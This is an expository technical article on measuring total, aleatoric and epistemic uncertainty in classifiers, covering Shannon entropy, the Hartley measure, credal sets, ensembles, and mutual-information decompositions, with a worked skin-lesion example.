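# Shannon entropy and the Hartley measure as baselines for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in classification

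## How a classifier represents what it does not know

A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign one of K labels to an input. Most modern classifiers output a probability for every label, and research on uncertainty in classification concerns how far to rely on that output for a particular input. The usual starting points are two measures from information theory: Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the outcomes, and the Hartley measure, which is the logarithm of the number of outcomes still possible. Much of the field consists of attempts to extend these measures to learned models and disputes about whether the extensions measure what their users want.

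A classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions into moles, melanomas (a cancer) and seborrhoeic keratoses (a harmless growth) can be uncertain about a label for two reasons. The first is that the photograph may not determine the answer. If, of a thousand lesions that look alike, 500 turn out under the microscope to be moles, 300 melanomas and 200 keratoses, then even a classifier with exactly the right frequencies would be wrong half the time. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome. The second is that the training photographs may have included too few lesions of this kind to establish the frequencies. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Total uncertainty covers both.

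*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty with the questions of whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both answers but can look up only the second.

Epistemic uncertainty is usually described as the part that more data can remove, and aleatoric uncertainty as the part it cannot. This distinction works as long as the problem stays fixed, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the problem can change. Suppose the clinic adds a magnified image of each lesion. Classes that overlapped in the plain photographs may now separate, which removes the randomness. But a richer input also takes more examples to learn from, so epistemic uncertainty goes up. The boundary between the two therefore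 depends on the inputs and the family of models the designer considers. That family may also contain no good model, and most methods don't account for this possibility, only for uncertainty about which member of the family is best.

The shorthand can fail even in a fixed problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which a hidden binary variable determines the label and ordinary training data carries no information about that variable. No amount of ordinary data reduces the resulting uncertainty, yet it is not randomness, and a single observation of another kind removes it entirely. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that two categories cannot cover everything researchers want to measure. They count four distinct quantities that the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty and three that it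 calls epistemic. Their objection is fair, and a number labelled "epistemic" means little without its definition, but the distinction still has some use.

### Four forms of prediction

The simplest output is a single probability vector, which is what an ordinary neural network produces. For the lesion, it might be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for mole, melanoma and keratosis, in that order. The vector expresses only aleatoric uncertainty, because nothing in it indicates how wrong these probabilities may be.

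A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over such vectors. The cheapest way to get one is an ensemble. Train three networks on the same data from different random starting points, and they may return three different vectors for the same photograph:

- network A: (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)
- network B: (0.5, 0.4, 0.1)
- network C: (0.3, 0.3, 0.4)

Giving each a weight of one third produces a second-order distribution whose average is again (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but which also captures the spread around that average. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) write in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* that larger differences between ensemble members' predictions suggest more doubt about which model is best. A Bayesian classifier also produces a second-order distribution. It starts from a prior distribution over models and reweights each model by how well it predicts the training data, which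 gives a posterior distribution. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for large networks, so practitioners draw a handful of models from an approximation to it and weight them equally, which in practice looks just like an ensemble.

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability vectors, all considered possible, without weights for how likely each one is. ("Convex" means that any mixture of two vectors in the set is also in the set.) The three networks give a triangle with corners A, B and C, which contains all their mixtures.

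The ensemble also supports other credal sets. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, take the lowest and highest probability that the networks give each class and include every probability vector within those ranges. Their set is larger than the triangle. It contains (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which no mixture of A, B and C can produce, since only C alone gives the mole a probability as low as 0.3. Shaker and Hüllermeier use a smaller set, letting each network's weight differ from equal by at most a factor of two. If the three networks fit the training data equally well, the probability of a mole then runs from 0.4 to 0.6, where the triangle allows 0.3 to 0.7. The size of a credal set therefore depends on how its designer chooses to construct it as well as on the evidence.

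The remaining form is a prediction set, a set of labels returned in place of a single one, here perhaps {mole, melanoma}. Conformal prediction, a method rooted in statistical testing, can build sets that contain the true label at least 90% of the time, on average over all photographs, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. It first scores the strangeness of, for example, 99 labelled photographs that the classifier did not train on. The score can be one minus the probability the classifier gives to the true label. The method then tries each label on the new photograph. Keratosis has probability 0.2, so it scores 0.8. If only six of the 99 photographs score at least that high, the new one, counting itself, is among the strangest 7 in 100, and keratosis is excluded at an error level of 10%. Melanoma scores 0.7. If 17 of the 99 score at least that high, the new photograph is among the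 strangest 18 in 100, so melanoma stays in the set, as does mole, which has a lower score.

A prediction set can contain two labels because the lesions look alike or because training data are thin, and the set does not show which. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) note in *probly* that conformal prediction has no clear way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A credal set can also yield a prediction set, by removing any label for which a single other label is more probable under every vector in the credal set. For the triangle, this rule removes no labels, because network C ranks keratosis first and gives mole and melanoma equal probability.

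### Lower and upper probability

A credal set gives each event a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. When the set consists of all mixtures of an ensemble's predicted distributions, these bounds are the minimum and maximum over the ensemble members, as *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) observes. An event's probability under a mixture is a weighted average of the members' probabilities, so it cannot fall outside their range.

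| | Mole | Melanoma | Keratosis | Mole or melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Network B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Network C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lower probability | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Upper probability | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Lower probabilities don't add the way ordinary probabilities do. In the average, 0.5 and 0.3 add to 0.8. The lower probabilities of mole and melanoma are 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 0.5, but the lower probability of "mole or melanoma" is 0.6. It is higher because mole reaches its minimum under network C and melanoma under network A, and no single distribution attains both minima. The extra 0.1 is support for the pair that can't be assigned to either label alone. The lower probability of a set of labels is also one minus the upper probability of the remaining labels. Here the remaining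 label is keratosis, whose upper probability is 0.4, so the lower probability of "mole or melanoma" is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

Different sets of probability vectors can have the same lower and upper probabilities, and González-García and colleagues criticise measures that rely on these bounds alone for this reason. In the lesion example, the triangle and the larger set of Wang and colleagues are two such sets. With three classes, every non-trivial event is either one class or all but one, so the two sets have the same bounds for every event, even though the larger set contains vectors that the triangle excludes.

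### Equal chances and no information

The uniform vector, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), shows why credal sets are worth their extra complexity. A clinic might arrive at it after examining thousands of lesions of one appearance and finding the three diagnoses equally common. A classifier might also output it for a type of lesion absent from its training data, because nothing favours any label. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whom Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge". A single probability vector represents both states identically, whereas the smallest and largest possible credal sets distinguish them. Known equal chances are represented by the single point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), with lower and upper probability both 1/3 for every label. Complete ignorance is represented by the set of all probability vectors, with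 lower probability 0 and upper probability 1 for every label.

A second-order distribution can also distinguish the lottery from ignorance, but averaging it removes the distinction. For example, three networks that all return the uniform vector represent the lottery, while three that are each certain of a different label represent something much closer to ignorance. The average is the uniform vector in both cases.

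Researchers still disagree about whether any distribution, second-order or not, can represent complete ignorance. A standard objection uses a cube whose side is somewhere between 1 and 2 metres. If the probability is spread evenly over the side, the chance that the side is under 1.5 metres is one half. If it is spread evenly over the volume, from 1 to 8 cubic metres, the chance of the same event is about 0.34. Someone ignorant of the side is equally ignorant of the volume, yet the two uniform distributions give different probabilities. Sets of distributions avoid this problem, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman report an argument by Daniel Lassiter that a learner who starts from the set of all possible priors never learns anything, because some of those priors are too extreme for any finite sample to shift. The designer therefore has to leave some priors out, and the choice of which ones looks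 arbitrary.

### From a representation to a number

All four forms represent uncertainty. Quantifying it is a separate step that reduces the representation to a single number, or to one number each for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. This reduction always loses information and requires a choice. For example, the corners of the triangle are not equally random, because network A gives one label a high probability while network C spreads probability almost evenly across the labels. A single figure for the credal set's aleatoric uncertainty must therefore be the smallest value, the largest, or some compromise between them.

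Different definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give opposite results for the same problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a two-class problem in which only two models remain, one certain of the first class and the other certain of the second. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it is defined by how many candidate models are left, since the data have eliminated all but two.

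People quantify uncertainty because many practical decisions require a ranking or a threshold. A clinic may let the classifier abstain on the most uncertain photographs and pass them to a dermatologist. A developer with a limited budget may pay experts to label the photographs most likely to improve the classifier, which is called active learning. A monitoring system may flag inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph of a tattoo. Total uncertainty is commonly used for abstaining and epistemic uncertainty for the other two tasks, although the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues only partly supports the latter choice.

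It is hard to check whether an uncertainty estimate is correct, because no data set contains true uncertainty values. A labelled photograph of a lesion records one diagnosis but not the probabilities of the others. When many experts have labelled the same image, the split of their votes reasonably approximates the true class probabilities, and Hofman and colleagues use such data to check estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. No comparable data exist for epistemic uncertainty, which depends on the learner as well as the image. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a criterion called epistemic calibration, which is meant to assess uncertainty estimates as ordinary calibration assesses predicted probabilities. Most researchers instead test uncertainty estimates indirectly, by measuring whether they improve a decision.

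### The accuracy-rejection curve

The most common indirect test of an uncertainty measure uses it to decide when the classifier should abstain. Evaluators remove test cases one at a time, from most to least uncertain, and plot the accuracy on those that remain. For example, suppose a classifier labels seven of ten photographs correctly, and its three errors rank first, second and fourth in uncertainty. Removing the four most uncertain photographs then raises accuracy from 70% to 100%.

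| Rejected | Remaining | Correct among the remaining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

From there the curve stays at 100%. It dips at three rejections because a correct answer has a higher uncertainty score than the last remaining error. If the scores carried no information, rejection would be random and the curve would stay at 70% on average.

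The area under the curve summarises it in one number. The formula in *CUSP* (2026) joins neighbouring points with straight lines. It stops when one case is left, so the maximum area is 0.9 rather than 1. The ten photographs give 0.836. A perfect ranking, with the errors in the first three places, would give 0.850, and a random one would give 0.63 on average. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) plots the mirror image, the error rate among the cases kept, and uses the perfect and random rankings as the bounds of what a measure can achieve.

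The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the curve unchanged, so the curve cannot show whether a value of 0.4 bits is too high. It also starts at the classifier's accuracy, so a better classifier with a worse uncertainty measure can have the better curve. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) describes such curves as a coarse visual aid that does not permit rigorous statistical comparison.

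Epistemic measures have a further difficulty because both randomness and ignorance cause errors. Suppose all three networks correctly return the probabilities (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) for a photograph. The best available answer, mole, is then wrong 60% of the time. An epistemic measure based on disagreement correctly gives the photograph a score of zero, but this score keeps it in the set until the end of the curve, where it will probably lower the accuracy.

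## Shannon entropy and the Hartley measure

The Hartley measure applies to a set of possibilities with no probabilities attached. For a set A with |A| members,

H(A) = log2 |A|.

The prediction set {mole, melanoma} scores log2 2 = 1 bit, all three diagnoses together score log2 3 = 1.58 bits, and a single diagnosis scores 0.

Shannon entropy applies to one probability distribution p over the classes:

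S(p) = −Σ p(y) log2 p(y),

where a class with probability 0 contributes nothing. The quantity −log2 p(y) is the surprise of outcome y. It is 1 bit for an outcome with probability 1/2, 2 bits for one with probability 1/4, and so on, and entropy is its average. For the lesion prediction (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the surprises are 1, 1.74 and 2.32 bits. Weighting each by its probability gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits. The three networks behind that average have entropies of 1.16 bits (A), 1.36 bits (B) and 1.57 bits (C). Network C comes close to 1.58 bits, the maximum for three classes, which only the uniform distribution reaches.

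### Origins in communication engineering

Both measures come from work on telegraphs and telephones. Ralph Hartley, an engineer at Bell Labs, developed his in *Transmission of Information* (1928) to work out how much a communication system could carry. He wanted a measure based on "physical as contrasted with psychological considerations", so it could not depend on what a message meant to the listener. Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley* quotes a passage that describes communication as a series of selections, each of which eliminates the symbols the sender might have chosen instead. In "Apples are red", the first word eliminates other fruit and the last eliminates other colours, but the sentence leaves the size of the apples open.

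The logarithm lets us add the information from successive selections. A message of n symbols from an alphabet of s symbols is one of s^n possible messages. The logarithm of that number is n log s, so doubling the length of the message doubles its information.

Twenty years later, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) adopted Hartley's logarithm and called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem". He added statistics. English uses E far more often than Q, and telegraph operators already saved time by giving E the shortest symbol, a single dot. Counting possible messages does not capture this saving because it treats them all as equally likely.

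One of Shannon's theorems implies that, for long sequences, entropy is the Hartley measure per case of the set of sequences that realistically occur. If the diagnoses of 10,000 lesions follow the frequencies (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) independently, there are 3^10,000 possible sequences of diagnoses, or about 2^15,850. Nearly all the probability falls on roughly 2^14,850 of them, which can be treated as equally likely for most purposes. The base-2 logarithm of their number, divided by 10,000, is 1.49, the entropy of a single diagnosis.

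Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker point out in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that Shannon had communication in mind, not the uncertainty of a subjective probability. Hartley did not set out to measure what a learner believes either. In communication, an engineer can count how often a source emits each letter, so the probabilities in the formula describe the source itself. A classifier's probabilities, however, are estimates, and if they are wrong, the entropy measures the spread of the wrong distribution.

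### The axioms

The two measures became reference points largely because each is the only function, up to the choice of unit, that meets its own short list of plausible requirements. *Generalized Hartley Measures on Credal Sets* (Bronevich and Rozenberg, 2021) gives both lists.

| Requirement | Hartley measure | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary condition | Zero only for a set with one member | Zero only if one outcome has probability 1 |
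| Label independence | Renaming the members changes nothing | Renaming the outcomes changes nothing |
| Monotonicity | A larger set containing A scores at least as much as A | (not on the list) |
| Expansibility | (not on the list) | Adding an outcome with probability 0 changes nothing |
| Additivity | H(A × B) = H(A) + H(B) | S(X, Y) = S(Y) + average entropy of X once Y is known |
| Subadditivity | Follows from monotonicity and additivity | S(X, Y) ≤ S(X) + S(Y) |

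The Hartley measure is additive, meaning that the joint uncertainty about two unrelated questions is the sum of their separate uncertainties. Suppose two photographs, each of a different patient, show either a mole or a melanoma. Each photograph has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the four possible pairs of diagnoses give 2 bits in total. If the clinic then discovers that both photographs show the same lesion, only two pairs remain and the joint uncertainty drops to 1 bit. Subadditivity means that a connection between two questions can lower their joint uncertainty but never raise it.

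Entropy is also additive when questions depend on each other. A dermatologist could first ask whether the lesion is a mole. If the probability of a mole is 0.5, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Half the time the answer is no, and melanoma and keratosis then have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. The total is 1 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.49 bits, the same as the entropy computed directly from the probabilities of the three diagnoses.

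Only the logarithm satisfies the Hartley requirements. Renaming the members of a set does not change its measure, so the measure can depend only on the number of members. Let f(n) be the measure of a set with n members. Additivity gives f(mn) = f(m) + f(n), and therefore f(n^k) = k f(n). Setting f(2) = 1 fixes the unit as the bit, so f(4) = 2 and f(8) = 3.

Comparing powers of 3 with powers of 2 gives the value of f(3). Since 3^10 = 59,049 lies between 2^15 = 32,768 and 2^16 = 65,536, monotonicity puts 10 f(3) between 15 and 16, so f(3) is between 1.5 and 1.6. Since 3^100 lies between 2^158 and 2^159, f(3) is also between 1.58 and 1.59. Higher powers narrow the interval around log2 3, and the same argument works for every n. Monotonicity is essential because the number of prime factors of n, counting repeats, also turns products into sums but would give a set of five possibilities a lower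 score than a set of four.

The formula for entropy then follows from additivity. Suppose ten microscope slides are equally likely to be picked, and five show moles, three melanomas and two keratoses. Picking one involves log2 10 = 3.322 bits. The same choice can proceed in two steps, first the diagnosis and then a slide with that diagnosis. The second step accounts for 0.5 log2 5 + 0.3 log2 3 + 0.2 log2 2 = 1.836 bits on average. That leaves 1.49 bits for the diagnosis, which matches the formula. This argument covers all rational probabilities, and continuity, which is one of Shannon's requirements, extends it to irrational ones.

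Requiring additivity only for independent questions would not single out entropy. The Hartley measure of the outcomes with nonzero probability, which is the logarithm of their number, is also additive over independent questions and meets every other requirement for entropy in the table. But it is not additive when a choice is made in dependent steps. It gives 1.58 bits for the three diagnoses taken together, but 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits when the question about the mole comes first.

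Shannon called his axioms "in no way necessary" for his theory and said that the real justification of his definitions lay in their implications, such as the theorem about long sequences. Research on classifiers relies on the axioms much more heavily than he did. It seems fair to ask which implications would justify the definitions when the task is to diagnose one lesion rather than to encode messages. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that additivity, the property on which both derivations mostly rely, matters much for prediction.

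### Two bits of randomness and two bits of ignorance

Suppose the clinic adds warts as a fourth diagnosis. If past cases show that all four are equally common, the entropy is 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2 bits. If the clinic knows only that the diagnosis is one of the four, the Hartley measure of that set is log2 4, again 2 bits.

In both cases, two yes-or-no questions would settle the diagnosis, for instance "Is it either a mole or a melanoma?" followed by a question that separates the remaining two. When the four diagnoses are known to be equally likely, the 2 bits measure randomness, and more data would not reduce them. When the clinic doesn't know the chances, the 2 bits measure its ignorance. More data might then show that such lesions are always melanomas, which would leave 0 bits, or that all four diagnoses are equally common, which would leave 2 bits of randomness.

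Shannon entropy equals the Hartley measure, log2 K, when all K classes are equally likely. Shannon presented Hartley's logarithm as the measure for equally likely choices. The same formula is also used to measure ignorance when no probabilities are available, without assuming that the classes are equally likely.

At one extreme, a credal set contains a single distribution; at the other, it contains every distribution over a given set of classes. Hüllermeier and colleagues treat the first case as purely aleatoric uncertainty and the second as purely epistemic. Most credal sets a classifier produces lie between the two. Bronevich and Rozenberg's axioms require a measure of total uncertainty to reduce to Shannon entropy in the first case and to the Hartley measure in the second. Upper entropy, the largest entropy of any distribution in the credal set, meets both requirements.

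The equality of the two scores also depends on a choice of units. Each list of axioms fixes its measure only up to a constant factor, and a separate convention assigns 1 bit both to a fair coin and to a pair of alternatives with no probabilities attached. Bronevich and Rozenberg consider a single measure of total uncertainty for belief functions, a well-behaved family of credal sets. Their axioms require only that ignorance between two alternatives score at least as high as a fair coin, so a scale on which ignorance scored 2 and the coin scored 1 would also be admissible. The axioms alone therefore give no reason to think that 2 bits of ignorance are exactly as bad as 2 bits of randomness.

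### Probabilities and the steep ends of the entropy curve

The Hartley measure does not depend on probabilities. The set {mole, melanoma} has a Hartley measure of 1 bit whether the two are equally likely or the mole has a probability of 0.98. The Shannon entropy of (0.98, 0.02) is only 0.14 bits.

This insensitivity also makes the Hartley measure a poor gauge of learning. Suppose new data narrow the range for the probability of a mole from 0.3–0.7 to 0.49–0.51. The clinic has learned a great deal, but mole, melanoma and keratosis all remain possible, so the score stays at 1.58 bits. It falls only when the evidence rules out a label, which rarely happens in a noisy problem. The generalised Hartley measure addresses this by using lower probabilities instead of a list of possible labels.

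Entropy does use the probabilities, but with two classes it is more sensitive to them near 0 and 1 than near 1/2. Raising the probability p of one class from 0 to 0.1 raises the entropy from 0 to 0.47 bits, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds only 0.03 bits. The slope of the curve is log2((1 − p)/p), which is zero at p = 1/2 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Hüllermeier and colleagues object that a measure for prediction should behave the opposite way. Rare events matter in communication, but a binary decision changes at 1/2, where entropy is nearly flat.

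The objection is weaker for a single probability than it may appear. With two classes, entropy falls steadily as the probability moves away from 1/2. Ranking photographs by entropy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the probability that the classifier's best guess is wrong, and an accuracy-rejection curve depends only on the order. The uneven slope matters when a measure averages or subtracts entropies. If two networks assign melanoma probabilities of 0 and 0.1, their entropies differ by 0.47 bits, even though both clearly reject melanoma. If they assign 0.45 and 0.55, they have the same entropy but disagree about the diagnosis.

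With three classes, entropy and the probability of error can even rank predictions differently. The prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an entropy of 1 bit, and its best guess is wrong half the time. The prediction (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a higher entropy, 1.37 bits, but its best guess is wrong only 40% of the time. A clinic that rejects photographs by entropy would send the photograph with the second prediction to the dermatologist first. That order suits a clinic that wants to know how many diagnoses remain possible, but not one that wants to avoid wrong labels.

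### Labels that have an order

Neither measure depends on how far apart the labels are. On a scale of mild, moderate, severe and fatal, an even split between mild and moderate has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does an even split between mild and fatal. The sets {mild, moderate} and {mild, fatal} also each have a Hartley measure of 1 bit. This follows from label independence, because swapping the names "moderate" and "fatal" turns one case into the other. The axiom is sensible for moles, melanomas and keratoses, which have no natural order, but not for degrees of severity.

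Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification in ordinal classification*, propose different axioms for ordered classes. Reversing the scale must leave the score unchanged, but no other rearrangement may do so in general. Uncertainty must also be greatest when the probability is split evenly between the two ends of the scale, not when it is uniform. In their credit rating example, a wrong guess about a customer whose rating is either poor or excellent is likely to cost more than confusing poor with fair. A lender for whom every wrong category costs the same would have no reason to accept this requirement.

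Variance satisfies these axioms if the classes are numbered 1 to K, but that numbering assumes equal steps between neighbouring classes. Haas and Hüllermeier suggest an alternative without numbering, which splits the prediction into K − 1 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it worse than mild?" and "Is it worse than moderate?", and adds up the uncertainty of the answers. The table gives the entropy, the variance and this sum for three predictions. The sum uses entropy to measure the uncertainty of each answer.

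| Prediction (mild, moderate, severe, fatal) | Entropy | Variance | Sum of entropies over the three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2 | 1.25 | 2.62 |
| (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 2.25 | 3 |

Haas and Hüllermeier compared fourteen measures on 23 standard data sets with ordered classes, using decision-tree models. They scored each measure by its prediction-rejection ratio, which is the improvement over random rejection divided by the improvement a perfect ranking would achieve. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance. They calculated the ratio separately for the share of wrong labels, the mean absolute error and the mean squared error. The last two grow with the distance between the predicted and true classes.

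Entropy was not significantly worse than the measures that take order into account when errors were counted as wrong labels, but it was clearly worse when they were measured by distance. On one data set of 1,473 cases in three classes, entropy had a ratio of 0.31 for wrong labels, compared with 0.24 for variance, but 0.03 for squared error, compared with 0.14 for variance. The size of the gap depends heavily on the data, and on 4,898 white wines in seven classes, the two measures were within 0.02 of each other on all three types of error.

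The benchmark results suggest that the distance between classes matters even when a prediction has a single peak, not only when it is split between two separate peaks such as mild and fatal. A measure that responds only to additional peaks did little better than chance on many of the data sets, which Haas and Hüllermeier take as a sign that most predictions had a single peak. Measures of spread still beat entropy when errors were scored by distance. Part of this advantage comes from the test itself. The variance of a prediction is close to its expected squared error, so variance should do well when squared error is the criterion.

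The contrast was sharper in a case study of how much of a repair bill a car manufacturer should cover as goodwill. The share runs from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and most past decisions were at one end or the other. For wrong labels, entropy had an average ratio of 0.71, while variance had 0.63, the lowest of all fourteen measures. For the two distance errors together, variance was highest at 0.67 and entropy lowest at 0.61. Summing entropies over the yes-or-no questions gave 0.67 both for wrong labels and for the distance errors. The study covers seven national markets, but two have the same number of claims and identical results to four decimal places, so the evidence may come from only six.

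The follow-up study, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, used ensembles of ten models to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Across all types of uncertainty together, it again found no significant difference for wrong labels, but a clear advantage in absolute error for measures that use the order of the labels. Entropy-based measures were better than variance-based ones at recognising inputs from an unrelated data set. Label order has little to do with that task, because it is the input that makes such cases unusual.

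## Conditional entropy and mutual information for ensembles and Bayesian classifiers

Entropy applies to one probability distribution, but an ensemble returns several. The standard way to measure an ensemble's uncertainty is to compare the entropy of the average prediction with the average entropy of the separate predictions.

Let p_1, …, p_M be the predictions of M networks for one photograph, and let p̄ be their average. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average, S(p̄). Aleatoric uncertainty is the conditional entropy:

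(1/M) Σ S(p_m).

If we knew which network was right, only the randomness in its own prediction would remain. We don't know, so we average over the networks. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, called mutual information:

I = S(p̄) − (1/M) Σ S(p_m).

The average prediction of networks A, B and C is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which has an entropy of 1.4855 bits. The entropies of their individual predictions average 1.3629 bits, and the difference, 0.1226 bits, is the mutual information. By this measure, only about 8% of the uncertainty about the lesion comes from not knowing which network to believe, even though A gives the mole a probability of 0.7 and C gives it 0.3.

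Mutual information also measures how far the networks lie from their average. Suppose network m has the right probabilities but the clinic predicts with p̄. The clinic's average surprise is then −Σ p_m(y) log2 p̄(y). Averaged over all the networks, this equals S(p̄), because the values p_m(y) average to p̄(y). Had the clinic predicted with p_m itself, its average surprise would have been S(p_m). The extra surprise is

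D(p_m ‖ p̄) = Σ p_m(y) log2 [p_m(y) / p̄(y)],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_m from p̄. Mutual information is the average of these divergences over the M networks. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so mutual information is zero only when all the networks agree. The divergences of A, B and C are 0.123, 0.066 and 0.179 bits. Network C has the largest because it gives keratosis twice the average probability.

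With two classes, the split separates ensembles whose average predictions are the same:

| Members of the ensemble | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first ensemble, the two networks each assign a fairly high probability to a different class. In the second, both networks assign probability 0.5 to each class.

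For a Bayesian classifier, the averages become integrals over the posterior, which developers approximate by applying the formulas above to a few sampled models. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the computation required for training usually limits ensembles to between five and ten networks. They expect such small samples to miss unlikely regions of the posterior, which mostly affects the epistemic estimate.

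### What a label reveals about the networks

Suppose exactly one of the two contradictory networks is right, and each is equally likely to be. Before the biopsy, the clinic has 1 bit of uncertainty about which one is right. If the biopsy returns the first class, the network that gave this class a probability of 0.9 becomes nine times as likely to be right as the other. The remaining uncertainty is the entropy of (0.9, 0.1), which is 0.469 bits. The other result would leave the same amount. One biopsy therefore provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the networks, which is the epistemic uncertainty in the table.

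The two numbers agree because mutual information is symmetric. The joint entropy of the label and the correct network is the same whichever is learned first, so the label gives as much information about which network is correct as knowing the correct network gives about the label. The mutual information for an ensemble of M networks therefore cannot exceed log2 M bits. In the second ensemble, a biopsy reveals nothing about which network is correct, because both networks gave its result the same probability.

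The split was first used for active learning. Wimmer and colleagues trace it to 2011 work by Neil Houlsby and colleagues, who wanted to choose the training examples whose labels would most reduce uncertainty about the model. Their score, known as BALD, is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters. Because mutual information is symmetric, BALD can be computed from the entropies of a few predictions, without computing a new posterior over perhaps millions of parameters for every possible label.

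*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* traces the idea further back to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on experimental design. It credits Yarin Gal with describing total uncertainty in 2016 as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic parts, and Gal and colleagues with applying these names to the entropy formula a year later. Stefan Depeweg and colleagues used the decomposition in Bayesian deep learning in 2018, and it soon became standard. By then, researchers were using a score for how much one label would reveal about a model to measure how little the model knows about the label. Many later disputes concern this change of purpose.

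### What the total and the average leave out

Wimmer and colleagues criticise all three components, mostly using two-class examples. With two classes, a prediction is the probability p of the positive class, and the second-order distribution represents uncertainty about p. The table shows how total uncertainty splits into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for five such distributions.

| Belief about p | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
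|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform on [0.3, 0.7] | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Uniform on [0.45, 0.85] | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

The first three beliefs have the same total entropy because it depends only on the average value of p. Wimmer and colleagues find this odd, because a learner with the uniform belief supposedly knows nothing, while one who has narrowed p down to 0 or 1 knows a great deal. They also find it odd that the last belief has a lower total than the third, since the last arguably reflects less knowledge.

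They concede that uncertainty about the label may well be the same in the first three cases. It is the same for someone who has to name one label now. All three learners should accept the same bets on the next case, and none can do better than guessing. The objection holds only if total uncertainty is also meant to include uncertainty about p, which matters to a clinic that can wait for more data but not to one that must decide today.

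The aleatoric component has a more serious problem. If the learner knows nothing about p, the true randomness of the outcome could be anything from 0 bits, when p is 0 or 1, to 1 bit, when p is 0.5. The conditional entropy of 0.72 bits is an average over the learner's beliefs, not a lower or upper bound on the true randomness. Wimmer and colleagues argue that the learner doesn't know enough to justify such a precise figure.

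The average would be fully justified if a clinic had studied many types of lesion and found that the proportion of melanomas varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across types. The expected randomness for a lesion of a randomly chosen type would then in fact be 0.72 bits. A learner who adopts the uniform distribution only for lack of anything better gets the same figure, but it comes from the choice of prior.

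Conditional entropy can therefore change with the learner's beliefs, even though the randomness it estimates stays fixed. This dependence is also one argument against adding the components together.

### Ignorance and disagreement

The epistemic component of the uniform belief is only 0.28 bits, well below its aleatoric component. The uniform distribution is a common Bayesian prior, and Wimmer and colleagues would expect nearly all the uncertainty to be epistemic before any data arrive. The epistemic component instead reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a learner who is sure that p is either 0 or 1, even though that learner has ruled out every other value and needs only one label to find out which is correct.

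They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. Most values under the uniform distribution lie fairly close to its mean of 0.5, so their average divergence from the mean is small, while the values 0 and 1 are as far from the mean as possible. The same ambiguity appeared in the earlier example of two surviving models that are each certain of a different class.

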